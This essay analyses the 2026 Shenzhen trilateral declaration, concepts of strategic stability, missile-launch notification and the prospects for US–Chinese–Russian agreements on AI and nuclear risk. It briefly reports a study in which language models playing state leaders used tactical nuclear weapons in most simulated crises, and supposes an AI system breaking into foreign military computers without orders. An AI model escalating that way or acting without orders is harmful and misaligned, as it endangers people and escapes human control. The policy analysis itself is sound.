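Xi, Putin and Trump met for about 80 minutes on 19 November 2026, during a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. In the opening paragraph of their declaration, published by Xinhua, they "committed to maintaining strategic stability and international security". They did not define either. Four points follow:

1. They committed to reforming the United Nations so that it can respond better to global challenges, but named no reform.
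2. They plan to produce and supply more refined petroleum products. They gave no quantities.
3. They stressed state consent and the immunity of state officials, and said that the International Criminal Court must not abuse its jurisdiction. The court has issued an arrest warrant for Putin, and the United States has imposed sanctions on the court.
4. They reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

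The phrase "strategic stability" comes before all four points, so each government can interpret it differently. Beijing and Moscow can connect it with the UN and state consent, both familiar parts of the broad concept, while Washington can connect it with the fourth point alone. The wording was therefore easy to accept, but it does not help negotiators decide what to negotiate about.

The promise on proliferation has the same weakness. American officials would probably think first of Iran and North Korea, but six months earlier China and Russia had expressed concern about Japan and some European countries.

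The three leaders promised less than their governments had in January 2022, when China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States issued a joint statement on preventing nuclear war. Besides the sentence about nuclear war, the five governments affirmed that they did not target their nuclear weapons at one another. They also said they wanted progress towards a world without nuclear weapons, "with undiminished security for all". Kimball points out that the Shenzhen declaration contains no such goal.

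Bonnie Glaser, in the German Marshall Fund's *The Trump-Xi-Putin Trilateral* (2026), notes that the leaders set no timetable or targets and named no delegations. She still considers the nuclear dialogue the most important item because it is much more achievable than cuts. The dialogue could cover crisis communication, nuclear doctrine, new technologies and each country's suspicions about the others' nuclear testing. Michael Froman wrote in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Six Experts on the Significance of Trump, Xi, and Putin's First Trilateral* (2026) that "optics took precedence over substance", and wondered whether the three would develop the format into something more serious.

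Russian officials have since lowered expectations further. On 20 November Ryabkov said the summit might be a starting point, but there were no grounds to expect formal arms control talks, either with the United States alone or among the three. According to the newspaper Kommersant (2026), he also said it would be rash to reduce stability to nuclear weapons alone, because new kinds of weapon had appeared. Five days later, the Russian site Life.ru (2026) reports, Putin's aide Yuri Ushakov told journalists that diplomats would continue the work begun in Shenzhen, but that no three-way consultations on nuclear risks were planned yet. Ryabkov was answering a question about arms control, so he did not strictly contradict the declaration, in which the leaders promised only a dialogue on risks.

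### Three concepts the negotiators could choose from

The table sets out what each concept would mean for a negotiation.

| | Narrow | Middle | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | incentives to strike first with nuclear weapons or to build more of them | the same, plus missile defences, space weapons and conventional counterforce | all of this, plus alliances and political conduct |
| What they would negotiate | warheads, missiles, bombers and alert levels | also interceptors, anti-satellite weapons and intermediate-range missiles | also bases, nuclear guarantees, and disputes such as Ukraine and Taiwan |
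| What they could verify | launchers well, stored warheads poorly | ground-based interceptors well, the purpose of satellites poorly | deployments in part, intentions not at all |
| Who would probably refuse | China, and Russia unless missile defence is included | the United States, and China over its own missiles | the United States and its allies |

**The narrow concept** has the best record, because Russia and the United States spent decades working out how to inspect and count nuclear forces. But their rules would fit China badly. New START limited warheads on deployed missiles, while China keeps nearly all its warheads in storage. No arms control treaty has included inspections to count stored warheads.

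Launchers are a more promising unit. New START allowed each side 700 deployed missiles and bombers. China has about 475 launchers for intercontinental missiles, roughly 70 missile tubes on submarines and a few nuclear bombers, for a total of more than 550. Many of the silos may be empty, but satellites can count them either way. A common ceiling on launchers, unlike one on warheads, would thus put the three countries in a similar position.

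Even so, Beijing would have to reveal much more about its forces than it does now, and would get no limit on Golden Dome in return. Moscow also objects that missile defence would remain unlimited. The United States would find the narrow concept easiest to accept, though it would also want to count Russia's shorter-range warheads, which no treaty has ever limited.

The middle concept fits the first-strike scenario in the 2025 statement and would give each side something to trade. The United States could offer to limit interceptors in space in return for limits on Chinese silos, Russian shorter-range weapons or both countries' anti-satellite weapons.

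The size of the cap would be hard to agree on, however, even if Washington were willing. In the model by Lair and colleagues, the United States would need about 5,600 satellites to counter four fast-burning North Korean missiles launched together. The same satellites could engage about 23 missiles from China's silos at Hami, because those may burn for nearly twice as long. In the earlier worked example, 32 Chinese warheads survived a first strike, so a cap high enough to counter North Korea could still threaten most of China's retaliation, if the interceptors worked. If China switched to missiles that burn out in 100 seconds, the satellites could engage only about five. The right cap therefore depends on how China designs its missiles as well as on how many satellites the United States launches.

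A cap on space-based interceptors might require inspections before launch, because interceptors are hard to tell from communications satellites. Limits on intermediate-range missiles would be easier to verify, since Washington and Moscow have verified such limits before, under the INF Treaty. China would object most strongly to these limits because it relies on such missiles far more than the United States or Russia does.

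American politics is probably the largest obstacle. A treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the Senate. When the Senate approved New START in 2010, it insisted that the treaty placed almost no limits on missile defence, and Golden Dome has hardened that position.

The broad concept would put American nuclear guarantees, and perhaps Taiwan and Ukraine, on the agenda. Inspectors cannot check whether an American president would risk a nuclear war for Japan the way they can check for a missile launcher in the Philippines. Few allies would let Washington negotiate away their guarantees in talks they did not attend. Russia and China might also dislike the results if other governments applied the concept to Russian weapons in Belarus or to China's defence treaty with North Korea.

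Ideas from the broad concept could still appear in a preamble, as they do in many treaties, but limits could not be based on them because the parties would be unable to tell whether anyone had complied.

### Notice of missile launches under each concept

Advance notice of missile tests is one example of how the choice of concept would change an agreement. Under a 1988 agreement, the United States and Russia give each other at least 24 hours' notice of when and where they will test-launch a long-range ballistic missile and where it should land. China and Russia have a separate arrangement. China and the United States have none, although China gave the United States some notice before firing an intercontinental missile into the Pacific in September 2024.

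In July 2026 the US State Department urged China to commit to giving notice of intercontinental missile tests and space launches, according to the Lebanese broadcaster Al-Manar (2026). Isabelle Williams, writing the day before the Shenzhen summit in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump, Xi, and Putin's nuclear moment* (2026), proposed talks on a US–Chinese notification agreement to complement the US–Russian and Chinese–Russian ones. Each of the three countries would then warn both of the others, without needing a three-way negotiation.

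Under the narrow concept, advance notice of a missile test is useful because it prevents the test from looking like an attack. In January 1995 Russian radar crews detected a Norwegian research rocket and raised an alarm that reached President Yeltsin. Norway had announced the launch, but the message had not reached the crews. The danger of a similar mistake in China will grow if Beijing moves towards launching its missiles as soon as its sensors detect an attack. Compliance is easy to check, because satellites and radars would detect any unannounced launch. China would reveal a little, since the United States could send ships and aircraft to observe a test, but China would not have to disclose how many missiles it has.

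Under the middle concept, the three would also announce tests of interceptors, anti-satellite weapons and conventional intermediate-range missiles. China would probably have to send the most notices. The Pentagon counted about 135 Chinese ballistic missile launches for testing and training in 2021, more than the rest of the world combined, excluding launches in war zones. The three would announce space launches as well, as the State Department has requested. Beijing could learn from a notice when an American rocket would take off, but it would have to trust Washington about whether the rocket carried an interceptor.

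Under the broad concept, governments would want warning of military activity near their borders, such as the arrival of American launchers in the Philippines or a joint patrol by Chinese and Russian bombers. There is a precedent in the 2011 Vienna Document, in which European countries, Russia and the United States agreed to announce large land exercises 42 days in advance. But Russia stopped taking part in 2023, and an Asian version would need the consent of Japan, the Philippines and others.

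The narrow version is the one to start with because it needs only one new agreement between two countries, and both could check it with equipment they already have.

### Should root causes come first?

In their 2025 statement, China and Russia put resolving the root causes of disputes ahead of managing crises, because they doubted that measures to reduce nuclear risks could otherwise last. Recent history gives them some support, since political disputes ended both countries' talks with the United States. The United States and Russia held three meetings of a strategic stability dialogue in 2021 and early 2022, but Washington broke it off after Russia invaded Ukraine. China and the United States discussed nuclear arms control in November 2023, but Beijing chose not to continue, and in July 2024 it cited American arms sales to Taiwan as the reason.

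But rival states have agreed on some measures, and kept to them, when relations were much worse. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, and agreed on rules to prevent naval incidents in 1972, while the United States was fighting a Soviet-armed opponent in Vietnam. In 2023 Russia suspended New START while fighting a Ukrainian army supplied with American weapons, but said it would keep giving notice of missile tests under the 1988 agreement. China and Russia promised in 1994 not to use nuclear weapons first against each other, before they had reached a complete political settlement. They settled the last part of their border ten years later.

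Crisis management might encourage risk-taking, which is a better argument for putting root causes first. The US Navy may operate more boldly near the Chinese coast if it knows that a hotline will help to contain an accident. But American ships and aircraft already operate there without reliable crisis communication, so China gains little safety by withholding it.

The governments also disagree about the root causes. Moscow blames NATO enlargement for the war in Ukraine, while Western governments blame Russia's decision to invade. Beijing attributes tension over Taiwan to American support for the island, and Washington attributes it to China's threat to use force. If each side must accept the other's account of the causes before they discuss accidents, the talks will probably never begin. Beijing and Moscow were right that political disputes can end a dialogue, but that is a reason to choose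 measures that can survive a dispute, such as notice of missile launches.

### Did Xi change China's position in Shenzhen?

Xinhua's *Xi chairs groundbreaking China-Russia-U.S. summit with Putin, Trump* (2026) reports that at the summit Xi asked the three countries to set up "crisis communication and prevention mechanisms" to reduce misjudgements and keep friction from escalating. He did not say that they had to resolve their political disputes first. This is a change of emphasis from the 2025 statement.

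Xi also kept much of the older view. He asked the three countries to respect each other's core interests, stay away from each other's red lines and take every country's legitimate security concerns seriously. He had also reaffirmed the 2025 statement with Putin only six months earlier. Xi seems more likely to want both political respect and crisis management than to have abandoned the idea of root causes. The next large American arms sale to Taiwan will be a better test. Trump said in May that he was holding back a package worth up to $14 billion and called it "a very good negotiating chip". If he approves such a sale and China keeps talking, China's position will have changed in practice.

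Xi also omitted the familiar condition that the United States and Russia must make deep cuts before China joins arms control, the Arms Control Association notes, although he called for the complete prohibition and eventual destruction of nuclear weapons. The omission is weak evidence of a new policy, because Xi was hosting a friendly summit and had no need to list his conditions, and the leaders had agreed only to a dialogue on risks. China has taken part in such discussions among the five nuclear powers since 2010 without demanding cuts first.

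Trump's own account may be more significant. On the morning of the summit, he told Fox News that when he asks China to stop building nuclear weapons, the Chinese ask whether he will cut 2,000 of his. If this is accurate, China has replaced a vague precondition with a specific number and a possible trade. A cut of that size would leave the United States with a stockpile of about 1,700 warheads, still nearly three times China's. The United States also has more than 1,300 retired warheads waiting to be dismantled. If those counted, it could make about two-thirds of the cut without reducing its military stockpile. But Trump was paraphrasing, and no Chinese official has publicly confirmed the offer.

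### Agreeing on measures without agreeing on a concept

The three governments could leave strategic stability undefined and work on particular measures. The five-power statement of January 2022 shows how little an agreement on words can achieve. Fifty-two days after the five governments issued it, Russia invaded Ukraine, and within a week Putin had publicly ordered his nuclear forces to a higher state of readiness. In May 2026 China and Russia were still calling on the United States, Britain and France to comply fully with the statement. Each side can cite it against the other because it includes no specific steps that a government could be shown to have missed.

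The US–Russian dialogue of 2021 is a more encouraging example. The two sides set up one working group on future arms control and another on "capabilities and actions with strategic effects". The second group's title was broad enough for Russia to raise missile defence and the United States to raise new Russian weapons without first agreeing on what strategic stability meant. The dialogue ended because of the war in Ukraine, and a shared concept of stability would not have saved either that dialogue or the US–Chinese talks of 2023.

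Officials from the five nuclear powers met again in New York in the week of 5 October 2026. France, which chairs the group, wants it to begin talks on strategic stability that could lead to a "new security framework". France, Britain and the United States have also proposed talks on monitoring nuclear tests, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026). Visits to test sites would be a natural measure, because China, Russia and the United States could want them for different reasons. But Chinese officials denied an American media report that Beijing had proposed visits to nuclear laboratories. The day before, Yeaw had repeated the charges of secret Chinese and Russian testing in a public presentation that diplomats described as "confrontational".

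Kimball has proposed a more ambitious plan in which all five countries would freeze the size of their nuclear forces, above all long-range missiles and bombers. They would also promise not to put more warheads on existing missiles and bombers, while the United States and Russia resumed talks on a successor to New START. The promise on warheads matters a great deal because the United States has about 1,900 undeployed warheads, three times China's entire stockpile, and now that New START has expired, no treaty prevents it from loading some of them.

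Even a freeze, which looks simple, would soon require a shared concept of stability. The participants would have to decide whether China could put missiles into silos it has already built, and satellites alone might not show whether the United States was adding warheads to its submarines. China would also ask why it should stop adding missiles while the United States could keep adding interceptors. To answer that, the three governments would have to decide whether missile defences affect strategic stability, which is the main difference between the narrow concept and the middle one.

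## What do the statements imply for an international agreement on AI?

China and Russia have said too little about AI to show what they would want from an agreement on it. Their statements do suggest that a limit on how powerful AI systems may become would be hard to negotiate. Such a limit would also settle which country is ahead, and China and Russia have long objected to American efforts to stay ahead. Washington and Beijing can promise to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, or to warn each other of accidents, without agreeing on what stability means.

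### The passages on AI and export controls

In the UN-circulated version of their 2019 statement, Xi and Putin wrote that using new science for military purposes might harm strategic stability and change how countries fight. They wanted the UN to study the effects and consider legal rules, but did not name any technology.

The 2025 statement, published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, has one sentence on AI. It calls for more cooperation on military uses of AI, mainly in the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. Another sentence opposes using export controls "to technologically and economically contain other States" and rejects "unilateral restrictive measures". The export controls it refers to are those under the treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, so the sentence is not obviously about computer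 chips, but "unilateral restrictive measures" would cover American limits on chip exports.

Xi and Putin made their sharper complaints about AI in the general declaration they issued alongside the 2025 statement. According to China Daily, they wrote that AI should not become a geopolitical tool for maintaining hegemony, and objected to "maliciously disrupting" the international AI supply chain. TASS's *Russia, China oppose use of AI by individual countries to maintain dominance* reports that they repeated the point about hegemony in May 2026. According to the translation by Friends of Socialist China, Russia also welcomed China's plan for a World AI Cooperation Organisation.

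In Shanghai on 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement founding the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. The agreement commits the organisation to the purposes of the UN Charter and to "extensive consultation", according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Agreement signed to establish World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). The organisation is independent of the UN, although China and Russia usually want the UN to take the lead. Fortune (2026) lists Russia among the signatories and reports that the organisation is widely seen as a response to the United States. Xi's offers that week concerned access to AI and included 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years.

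In October 2026 the Chinese and Russian prime ministers agreed in a joint communiqué to use the new organisation, and that each country would regulate AI under its own laws, with respect for national sovereignty. The AI projects they listed are civilian, including a pilot in which institutions will train shared models for industry and medicine without handing over their raw data. The emphasis on sovereignty could matter more for an AI agreement than the remarks about hegemony, because governments might need to inspect each other's data centres to check compliance with limits on AI.

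### How AI could make a first strike more tempting

Under the narrow concept of stability, AI matters if it gives a nuclear power a new reason to strike first. It could do so by finding hidden weapons, speeding up decisions or helping to attack command networks.

Missiles on trucks survive mainly because they move. Suppose a launcher drives at 40 kilometres an hour. A satellite photographs it, analysts take an hour to find it in the image, and a missile needs another 30 minutes to arrive. By then the launcher could be anywhere within 60 kilometres. If one nuclear warhead destroys any launcher within 5 kilometres, the attacker needs about 144 warheads to cover the area. If software finds the launcher in one minute instead of an hour, the attacker needs about 17. If the missile also comes from a submarine 15 minutes away, the attacker needs about five.

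Faster analysis therefore helps the attacker a great deal, but AI does not shorten a missile's flight, and a launcher can move during that time. To destroy each launcher with one warhead, the attacker would have to track all of them at about the same time and correct each missile's course in flight. Roads, hills and tunnels can make this easier or harder.

Submarines are even harder to detect. Software can pick a faint sound out of background noise, but only if a sensor was near enough to record it. China has more to fear from such software than Russia does, because Chinese submarines have to pass through closely watched straits.

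Specialists disagree about how far AI could undermine nuclear deterrence. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018), by Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn of RAND, an American research institute, drew on workshops with nuclear and AI experts. It concluded that AI could upset deterrence even if it worked badly, as long as an opponent believed that it worked. In his book *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023), Geist argued that AI could also help the side that is hiding, by making deception more convincing. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani doubted in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025 that even a large lead in AI would let a country disarm a major nuclear power. None of these writers had access to the best military sensors, whose performance is secret, and AI has improved very quickly since they wrote.

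Wu Riqiang argues that China long relied on attackers being unsure whether they had found all its missiles. If he is right, software that reduced this uncertainty, even without eliminating it, would weaken China's deterrent. China would probably respond by building more missiles, as with missile defence.

AI could also speed up a decision to retaliate. If China moves towards launching on warning, software that sorts the sensor data could give its leaders more time to judge an alarm. But no country has ever been attacked with nuclear missiles, so developers would have to train the software on simulated attacks. A human supervisor is useful only if they have the time and confidence to overrule the software. In September 1983 sunlight on clouds caused a Soviet warning system to report five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he thought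 a real attack would involve far more than five.

For *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three leading language models play the leaders of rival states in 21 simulated nuclear crises. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in about 95% of them. The number of games is small, and the rules offered nuclear use as one step on a ladder of options. No government is known to plan on letting a model decide whether to use nuclear weapons, so the result is a better warning about models that advise leaders than about models that replace them.

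Finally, AI can find flaws in software, including that of nuclear command networks. A government that doubts whether its launch order would get through has a reason to give the order early, or to let commanders fire on their own authority. James Acton pointed out in 2018 that many warning and communication systems serve both nuclear and conventional forces. A country that broke into one of them to spy, or to win a conventional battle, could therefore seem to be preparing a nuclear attack. Defenders can use the same AI tools to find and repair the flaws first, so it is hard to say whether attackers or defenders gain more.

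### What the broad concept would add

If Beijing and Moscow applied the broad concept to AI, they would probably raise several subjects alongside safety. The table lists these subjects, which are inferred from what the two governments say about weapons. Neither government has published such a list.

| Position on weapons | Probable position on AI | Closest passage so far |
|---|---|---|
| no country should seek decisive military superiority | no country should seek a decisive technological advantage | AI as a tool of hegemony (2025 and 2026) |
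| no country should gain security at others' expense | the United States should relax its chip controls | export controls and AI supply chains (2025) |
| alliances are part of the military balance | computing power that allies can use counts towards the American total | none |
| the UN should have the central role in arms control | all countries should help to write the rules, preferably at the UN | legal rules (2019), the UN expert group (2025) |

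Any limit on AI capability would cause trouble because the American and Chinese governments would judge it by its effect on the balance between them, as well as by its safety purpose. Suppose, with invented numbers, that American companies have ten units of computing power for training AI and Chinese companies have two. A freeze would preserve the American lead of five to one. An equal cap of five would halve the American total and let Chinese companies more than double theirs. Limits on nuclear warheads raise the same problem.

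The United States openly wants to keep its lead in AI. In May 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who handles the AI talks with China, said keeping it was "of utmost importance" and that Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails because the United States was ahead (Lawder 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*).

A large lead in AI could also be dangerous under the narrow concept of strategic stability. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that a state would try to stop a rival from building AI far beyond human ability, since the rival might then be able to disarm it. The threatened state could sabotage the project through cyberattacks or, in the extreme case, by bombing the data centres. They expected the threat of sabotage to restrain everyone, much as the threat of retaliation restrains nuclear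 powers. But nobody knows how to tell from outside when an AI project has become threatening enough to attack, whereas a government can see a missile launch. China and Russia do not make this argument in their statements, although it would be a more precise objection to American dominance than the one they make.

### Why the texts may prove little

The inference is based on a few sentences. The sentence on AI in the 2025 statement contains no accusation. The complaints about hegemony appear in general declarations that also cover tourism, sport and wildlife, and in May 2026 the two governments introduced AI as a matter of economic and social development. Diplomats may have included AI in the general declarations because every summit declaration now has a paragraph on it.

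China's conduct is stronger evidence against the inference. According to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026), the two sides kept chip export controls out of the discussion when Bessent proposed the system to Chinese officials in September 2026. Beijing accepted it within a week, evidently without insisting on settling the dispute over technology first.

Some Chinese scholars, however, do connect AI with strategic stability. Fudan University (2026) described the Trump–Xi meeting of May 2026 as promoting a relationship of "strategic stability" and bringing AI into "a more pragmatic framework for bilateral strategic dialogue". Talks and alerts also require almost no concessions from China, which has similarly been willing to discuss nuclear risks while refusing limits on nuclear weapons. The inference is therefore weak for measures against accidents and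 more plausible for limits on computing power or on the training of advanced models, which nobody has yet asked China to accept.

### The chip rule of November 2026

The United States tightened its restrictions on exports of advanced AI chips to China just before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026). Stan's *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump* (2026) describes the curbs as an issue for Trump at a meeting where Xi was promoting cooperation. The presidents still agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, so the dispute over chips did not prevent a modest agreement on safety.

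Chip controls resemble missile defence in some ways. The United States regards both as protection and will not bargain over either, while China regards both as attempts to gain superiority. Controls may also intensify the competition they are meant to win, because they give China a stronger reason to make its own chips. But the two differ greatly, since an interceptor can stop a retaliatory missile, while most AI chips are used commercially and give nobody a reason to fire first. Under the narrow concept, controls could even help stability if they delayed tools for hunting submarines, but they would delay only China's tools, and the United States has more attack submarines to use them.

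American politics leaves little room for a trade that loosens chip controls. After the May summit, Democrats on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee welcomed talks on keeping advanced models from non-state actors, but warned that AI safety talks must not become "a Trojan Horse for technological surrender". Trump's critics wanted stricter chip controls than he did.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

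Xi and Joe Biden agreed in Lima on 16 November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Two months earlier, China had declined to adopt a similar pledge at a conference on military AI in Seoul. GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* reports that 60 of the 100 countries there promised to keep humans in control of "all actions" concerning the use of nuclear weapons.

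The wording may explain why China accepted the Lima understanding but not the commitment covering "all actions". That phrase could include processing warning data and choosing targets, where China may want to use AI, while the Lima understanding covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. China may also have preferred to make the promise directly to the United States, as one great power to another.

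The Lima understanding is not a treaty, and the two governments have no way to check it. A satellite can photograph a silo, but it can't show whether software wrote the recommendation that an officer approved. The governments could describe their procedures to each other, which would show what each means by human control. The promise is still worth having because neither side has to give up any weapons, and neither has an obvious interest in letting a machine start a nuclear war.

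After the Shenzhen summit, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had reached a much wider agreement, under which humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). A person could take part by approving each target, or merely by switching on a weapon that then chooses its own targets. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the agreement will work. The three-way declaration of the same day, published by Xinhua, does not mention AI.

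Russia is not part of the Lima understanding or of what Bessent described, and the organisers of the Seoul conference excluded it over its invasion of Ukraine. It has made no comparable promise that is publicly known. It inherited a Soviet system called Perimeter, designed to pass on launch orders if an attack killed the country's leaders. By most accounts, officers in a bunker would still have to act before any missile could be launched, so Russia could probably make such a promise without changing its forces.

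### The American–Chinese talks

The 2026 AI talks between the United States and China began with a shared concern about non-state actors. According to Lawder, officials from the two countries discussed a protocol in Beijing in May to keep such actors from exploiting the most powerful models. During Xi's visit to Washington in September, the two countries established a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to set up a channel for reporting incidents.

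The United States and China describe the subject of their dialogue slightly differently. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House calling it a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) refers to AI. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and uses "super intelligence" for the whole technology. The difference is probably harmless for now, but it would matter in a binding text because superintelligence usually means AI far more capable than people. BigGo Finance reports that Trump said in Shenzhen that he and Xi had discussed superintelligence without defining it.

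In a speech on 10 November, reported in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said he wanted the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He also wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". But in September Trump had said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

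The incident channel is the part closest to nuclear practice. If an experimental American AI system broke into Chinese military computers without orders, a quick message from Washington could keep Beijing from treating the intrusion as an attack. Notice of a missile test keeps radar crews from raising an alarm in the same way. But Beijing would have to believe the message, and a government that had ordered the attack would send the same message. A channel also works only if somebody answers. In February 2023, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that the two countries need a habit of talking before an emergency comes.

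Russia is not part of these talks. Neither the May 2026 texts nor the prime ministers' communiqué suggests that China speaks for Russia in them.

### Autonomous weapons in Geneva

China and Russia named the UN expert group on autonomous weapons as the main place to discuss military AI. The group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one can block a decision. In November 2026 the parties met in Geneva to decide whether to negotiate a treaty.

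Russia delayed the opening of talks on autonomous weapons in a dispute over the rights of observers, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). According to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), a clear majority early in the week backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By Friday night its supporters were asking only for an "instrument" with binding and non-binding parts. At about two in the morning they offered to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three both phrases had been removed, and the conference agreed to "elaborate" an instrument.

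Løvold supports a treaty and blames both Russia and the United States. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributes the outcome to both. The legal status of the planned instrument is still undecided, and Løvold notes that either country can still veto a move towards binding rules.

Since 2018 China has supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but it defines them so narrowly, as weapons that nobody can stop once they have started, that the ban would cover few systems anyone is likely to build. Russia has more consistently opposed new law. The two countries can therefore name the same UN forum in a joint statement and want different things from it.

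Russia's conduct in Geneva also shows that a preference for the UN is little evidence of wanting a binding agreement. Russia demands a binding treaty on weapons in space, where the United States is ahead, but it would not accept the word "negotiate" for autonomous weapons, which it is developing during a war fought largely with drones. Consensus at the UN gives Russia a veto, which may be part of the reason it prefers that forum.

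The Geneva process would not settle the nuclear questions in any case, because the convention covers only conventional weapons.

### Does an AI agreement need Russia?

An agreement to limit the most advanced AI models would not need Russia at the start. American and Chinese companies build nearly all of these models, and Russia lacks the chips and companies to catch up soon. The United States and China could agree on testing before release, or even on a cap on computing power, and Russia could not defeat the agreement by building a rival model in the next few years. Leaving Russia out would also keep Ukraine and NATO off the agenda.

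Russia could still weaken such an agreement by using other countries' technology. Several Chinese developers publish their models for anyone to download, so a Russian agency can run and adapt a powerful model without training one. If the agreement restricted dangerous models, China would have to choose between withholding them from Russia, as it had promised the United States, and honoring its joint pledge with Russia to oppose technological containment.

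A promise of human control over nuclear weapons that leaves out Russia would omit the arsenal where a false alarm could do the most damage, because Russia has the largest stockpile and can launch part of its force within minutes. The five nuclear powers already meet to discuss nuclear risks, and they could adopt the Lima wording without discussing chips. The three leaders who met in Shenzhen could also add it to the agenda of the nuclear dialogue they promised there.

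Governments could negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons without the main military powers, as they did for anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. Those treaties were negotiated outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and China, Russia and the United States have joined neither. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could stigmatize them and bind many armies. It would not restrain Russia's use of drones in Ukraine, and Ukraine would be unlikely to give up its own drones while Russia was still using them.
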